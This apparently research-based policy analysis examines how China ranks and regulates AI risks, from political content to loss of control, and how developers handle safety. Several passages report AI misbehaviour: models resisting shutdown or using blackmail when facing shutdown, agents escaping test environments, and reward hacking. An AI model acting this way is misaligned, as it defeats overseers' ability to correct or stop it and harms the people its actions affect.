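The Straits Times reported that AI was due to feature prominently in talks between China and the United States later in September. The two governments had been quarrelling over each other's AI policies and business practices, and Beijing had rejected as groundless American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology. Any discussion of loss of control would have had to share time with these disputes. In early November AiSeek, a news aggregator, cited a Guardian report that Xi was expected to meet Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Both reports predate the meetings, so they are evidence of plans, not of any agreement on AI.

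Chinese diplomats continued to discuss military AI separately. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with it to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Chen's article, published the same month, presented better military algorithms as the way to gain the initiative in war. A government can hold both views, but Chen's gives its armed forces a reason to move quickly.

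China continued to work on AI legislation at home. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, had told a UN meeting in August that the country was accelerating research into a broader AI law. In early November the economic planning agency, the NDRC, said the planned laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek. The government also intended to write ethical guidance and safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment.

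Standards that begin at the development stage could cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, which were exempted in 2023. A company might then have to test such a model for deception or unauthorised copying before its own engineers relied on it. AiSeek describes the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI that might escape human control, and names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably affect.

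That description goes beyond what the NDRC had published. The plan had no text or timetable, and "life cycle" standards could deal mainly with data quality and cybersecurity. Their effect also depends on whether they are mandatory or recommended. The NDRC promised to review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones, which suits a fast-moving technology but gives companies little idea of what they will have to do.

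On 1 December the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published an article on its theory pages about building a "safe and controllable" system for developing AI. It called safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development, and quoted Xi's July instruction to strengthen awareness of risk. The NDRC had not yet published a draft of the standards that would define controllability for companies.

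## How the threats rank, and why

For now, China addresses each danger with separate policy instruments, and comparing them gives a rough ranking. If it passes a comprehensive AI law, the articles may show how the leadership weighs the dangers against each other.

The table below leaves out general criminal and civil law, which covers most serious harms whether or not AI caused them. It includes the Cybersecurity Law because that is the main law on AI companies' networks.

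| Threat | Strongest instrument | Legal force | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), with filing | Binding; a voluntary standard supplies the tests | Approval before release in practice; officials also test models; 1,245 services filed by October 2026 |
| Deepfakes | Deep synthesis provisions (2022); labelling measures and standard (2025) | Binding, including a mandatory standard | More than 98,000 accounts removed by early May 2026; some apps shut down |
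| Cyber and data security | Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) and the data laws | Law, with fines of up to 10 million yuan; the article on AI adds hardly any duties | OpenClaw restricted in banks and state bodies, March 2026 |
| Jobs and social order | AI companion rules (April 2026); Opinions on AI and employment (October 2026) | Companion rules binding; the Opinions direct officials | A Beijing arbitration ruling for a dismissed worker |
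| Weapons knowledge | The Framework (2024 to 2026) | Voluntary | None known |
| Loss of control | The Framework; opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Voluntary; the opinions direct officials | Alerts about OpenClaw; no known penalty |

Political content comes first because companies have to pass a test on it before release. Deepfakes and cyber security come next, though their order is debatable. Regulators wrote the deepfake rules specifically for AI and have enforced them against tens of thousands of accounts. Cyber security duties have a higher legal rank, and officials restricted OpenClaw quickly, but most of those duties are older than today's AI. Jobs and social order rank fourth and are rising.

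Weapons knowledge and loss of control are at the bottom because no binding AI rule deals specifically with either. Both would rank differently if the order depended on the seniority of the people who talk about them, and loss of control would be near the top because Xi has publicly asked for measures against it. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar reading of the rules from the Asia Society, a US institute, which says that China has no formal classification of AI risks like the European Union's, but has an implicit one with control of information in first place.

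### CAICT's ranking

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has come closer to an explicit ranking. In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, it weighed three things: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. The results, as Concordia AI summarises them, were these:

| Priority | What puts a risk there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe harm, high likelihood, already visible in current systems | None given |
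| Medium | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe harm, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Technology still at the trial stage, or a threat of limited scope | AI in emerging fields |

A simple calculation of expected loss could reverse the two middle rows. Suppose, with invented figures, that data leaks in one industry have a 50% chance of happening this year and would cost 10 million yuan, while loss of control has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would cost 10 trillion yuan. The expected loss is 5 million yuan for the leaks and 100 million yuan for loss of control, twenty times as much. CAICT must either consider loss of control much less likely than that or give severity less weight than this calculation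 does. Its method also comes close to counting likelihood twice, since a technology that nobody has built yet is both immature and unlikely to do harm soon.

One practical argument for this ranking is that officials can order a company to fix a leak today, but would struggle to write a detailed test for a system that doesn't exist. The argument is weaker if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, as TC260 warned in its 2025 Framework. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

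In another report two months later, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT acknowledged that the probability of AI displacing workers, or of someone using it for biological or chemical weapons, is hard to calculate, which is a problem for any ranking based on likelihood. It also cited foreign experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of trials when it faced shutdown.

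In September 2026 a CAC official went further and reported that agents had already escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Applying CAICT's method to those incidents would raise the scores for likelihood and maturity, and therefore the priority. But CAICT's rating was for artificial general intelligence, and CAICT could reasonably treat an agent that breaks out of a test as a separate risk. It had already extended its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover "frontier risks", the dangers of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China.

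The ranking doesn't show how CAICT would compare loss of control with political content, because CAICT gave no example of a high-priority risk. Its testing suggests that cyberattacks would qualify. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT didn't discuss weapons of mass destruction, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed that danger before.

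### Why content comes first

The most direct explanation is that the Party fears for its hold on power. If so, we would expect the rules to be strictest where AI could spread rival beliefs or bring people together, and officials to defend those rules even when they give way on others. Both predictions hold. In 2023 the CAC gave up its demand that chatbots be truthful but kept nearly all the political bans. Whether a service must file depends on its ability to sway or mobilise the public. Chinese models often refuse to help people organise, even in support of the government.

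Fear for the regime explains less about the rest of the rules. Many deal with fraud, addiction or unfair prices, and none of the seven items in the CAC's September 2026 list of campaign cases is openly political. This fear also can't explain by itself why no binding rule covers loss of control, since an AI that nobody could stop would threaten the Party too. Officials must also have thought the danger was remote or too hard to regulate.

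Another explanation is that the CAC writes most of the rules and its job is to control online content. As this explanation predicts, agencies with different jobs stress different dangers. The industry ministry treated the face-swapping app ZAO as a privacy problem, and the minister of state security wrote mostly about foreign enemies. The timing also fits. Singer and Sheehan describe the CAC as marginal to AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, when the science ministry led and regulated very little. The CAC then became the dominant regulator, and rules on content followed.

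But the CAC needs the Central Committee's approval before it drafts a rule, so the leadership shares responsibility for the result. The political bans also remained in the chatbot rules in 2023, when the economic planning agency and five other bodies joined the CAC in issuing them. The CAC's mandate explains why the rules look as they do, but not why the leadership left AI mainly to a content regulator.

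Officials may also tend to regulate what has already gone wrong. The rule on faked video came within three months of ZAO's launch, and the draft chatbot rules came less than five months after ChatGPT. The uproar over robotaxis in Wuhan apparently changed officials' minds about jobs, and the restrictions on OpenClaw came within weeks of its spread. By contrast, there is no known case in China of AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The pattern has exceptions. The deepfake provisions, which covered chatbots, came five days before ChatGPT, and the employment policy came before anyone had measured large job losses.

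If visible harm produces rules, the incidents of 2026 should lead to a binding rule on AI agents. There was none by early December, but only four months had passed since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British test environment. A longer delay would be better evidence against this explanation.

The last explanation is that Chinese models were behind American ones for years, so officials could leave the dangers of the most powerful systems to the United States. This fits the documents of 2023 and 2024, which described loss of control as a distant possibility, and the stronger language that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. It fits less well with the fact that, nearly two years after R1, China still has no binding rules on loss of control.

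The gap between American and Chinese models has become short. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in cyber capabilities. Chinese officials who wait to see what goes wrong with American models may have only four to six months before a Chinese model has the same capabilities. By comparison, the political test for chatbots took twenty months to go from a technical document to a national standard in force.

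Regime survival best explains which rules officials refuse to relax, and visible harm best explains when new rules appear. China's years of lagging behind explain much of their silence on loss of control before 2025, but little of the delay since then.

### Does a stronger China tighten control?

Singer and Sheehan offer a broader theory of when Beijing tightens its rules. When the leadership feels technologically vulnerable, it uses technology to drive growth and leaves companies more freedom. When it feels strong, it reasserts control. They divide the record into four periods:

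| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softened chatbot rules |
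| From early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Unsettled in July 2025 |

The current period is the best test of the theory because the leadership is confident while the economy is weak. Confidence should make leaders want more control, but the weak economy should make them hesitate. By July 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw some signs of tightening. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of the company's staff had reportedly handed in their passports. The new labelling rules were another sign.

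Since then, Beijing seems to have sought tighter control over content and know-how without slowing adoption. The CAC has added rules on AI companions and run large enforcement campaigns. By late October 2026, China also had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China*, did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. Over the same period, the government approved chatbots faster and set high targets for the use of agents.

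Four periods are too few to prove such a theory. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that confidence and growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier periods can't show which mattered more. Also, the crackdown started in 2020, a year of very low growth, and it had other causes, such as Xi's campaign against inequality.

Even if the theory is right, the "control" it describes is control over ideas and companies. Singer and Sheehan suggest that closer attention from the Party may make developers more hesitant to depart from its unwritten norms on the safety of advanced models. That could discourage a company from publishing alarming test results that nobody had asked for. So a more confident China could increase censorship without doing more testing for loss of control.

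### Concern, diplomacy or Party control

Officials may talk about loss of control because they fear it, or because talking about it helps them abroad or justifies more power for the Party. The term is too vague to show which of these reasons apply.

The best evidence that Chinese officials are really concerned about loss of control is what they tell each other. Xi raised technological loss of control at a closed Politburo session in January 2026, six months before he used the term in front of foreign leaders. State media mentioned loss of control over AI within days of the session, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 wrote its Framework mainly for Chinese readers and has made its warnings more concrete each year.

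A sceptic would reply that these statements have not required anyone to give anything up. No company has had to delay a model because of them, and Xi's January remark was not specifically about AI. The subject also seems to get less attention at higher political levels. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises, an expert group co-led by Zeng Yi warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. The official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts, rather than political leaders, were still driving the subject.

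China has spoken most plainly about AI risk at the UN Security Council, the Bletchley summit and the Shanghai conference, which suggests a diplomatic motive. A government that wants a say in global rules has good reason to use the same vocabulary as other countries. AI safety also became more useful diplomatically in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had put it back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, and new AI talks were among the main results of the summit between Xi and Trump in Beijing that May.

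Diplomacy can't fully explain these warnings, because they also appear in texts for Chinese ministries and developers. A lack of results from international talks doesn't prove that China is insincere, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse cooperation get only "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. In mid-2025, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes had no staff or budget of its own, so the talks might have achieved just as little even if China's leaders were sincere.

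The suspicion that concern about loss of control is a pretext for Party control comes from how the government uses related terms. Officials want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and "value alignment" in the latest Framework is partly about unlawful content. Tools and standards meant for runaway agents could therefore also be used for censorship.

On the other hand, TC260's stated worries include models that resist shutdown or deceive their testers, and a censor has little use for tests of either. The Party also has other ways to control AI companies, through filing, data laws and pressure on executives. If future tests check whether people can switch a model off, regulators are probably worried about loss of control, but if regulators add more questions about Party history under the same heading, the suspicion would look justified.

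The same official can have all three motives at once. Someone who cares only about the regime still has reason to fear a runaway AI, and a diplomat can use a danger to win influence while believing the danger is real. The evidence indicates that scientists, standards drafters and some CAC officials are sincerely concerned. It is weaker for the top leaders, who have named the danger but not yet required anyone to test for it.

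### What developers do in practice

Chinese developers publish little about the dangers of their own models. In a survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen had published the results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework. None had published one. Eight of the twenty signatories had failed to keep the promise, so the problem is not limited to China.

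CAICT reports that by January 2026, 22 companies had signed the domestic commitments it drafted, and 18 had disclosed how they were putting them into practice. This doesn't contradict Concordia AI's finding, because a company can describe its safety procedures without revealing its model's test results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was absent from the second round in July 2025.

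ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its test results, which helps persuade companies to take part but prevents customers from avoiding the riskiest models. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning steps of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. Safety researchers elsewhere often read a model's reasoning for signs of deception, a use CAICT has also described, but in this test it checked the reasoning, like any other text, for content that might break the rules.

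The most detailed Chinese plan for extreme risks comes from Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Their framework, published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. If a model crossed a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, its developer might then have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. The framework is voluntary, and the two organisations offered it as an example to others.

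Companies also have commercial reasons to put off safety work. In June 2026, Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, criticised developers in the CAC's official magazine for building models first and adding guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). CAICT observed that the safety team in a large company often belongs to a single department and struggles to coordinate the others.

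Concordia AI has since begun to test models itself. Its monitoring platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and at first tracked 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These trends are not specific to China, but they suggest that developers improve most at handling harmful requests from users, the kind of problem that content filters also address.

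Some Chinese companies did change their practices in the autumn. Concordia AI reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. All this came after Zhang and colleagues cited the count of three in thirteen, which may now be too low. No law specifically required these steps, and a company that took them voluntarily could reverse them.

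### Is the gap between words and rules closing?

Some specialists think binding rules are coming. Sheehan and Singer expect the Framework to preview future standards and regulations, as earlier Chinese guidance has done. AI Safety in China sees TC260's new working group as a sign that safety is becoming a higher priority, and suggests watching for an updated plan of AI safety standards. It also describes a major standards body's 90-page report on agents, which lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

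Zhang and colleagues see the test for political content as another reason for optimism. Regulators have shown that they can set numerical pass rates and make companies meet them before release, so they could do the same for dangerous abilities. This would be harder, because testing for dangerous abilities takes much more skill than testing political answers.

Other scholars see less movement. Zhang Linghan, who helped to draft the political test, said in an interview that Chinese rules on the most advanced AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government, according to ChinAI. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the system fragmented and weakly enforced. According to Concordia AI, he wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend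 development of AI that threatens human survival, but concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Technical standards are starting to catch up with official warnings, because committees now exist to write standards on agents and have begun to plan them. But the gap between warnings and legal duties has grown since 2024, as the warnings have become much stronger and developers still have no duty to test for loss of control. If the standards on agents proposed in spring 2026 take as long as the political test did, they will come into force around the end of 2027. Even then, companies could treat them as voluntary unless regulators tie them to filing.
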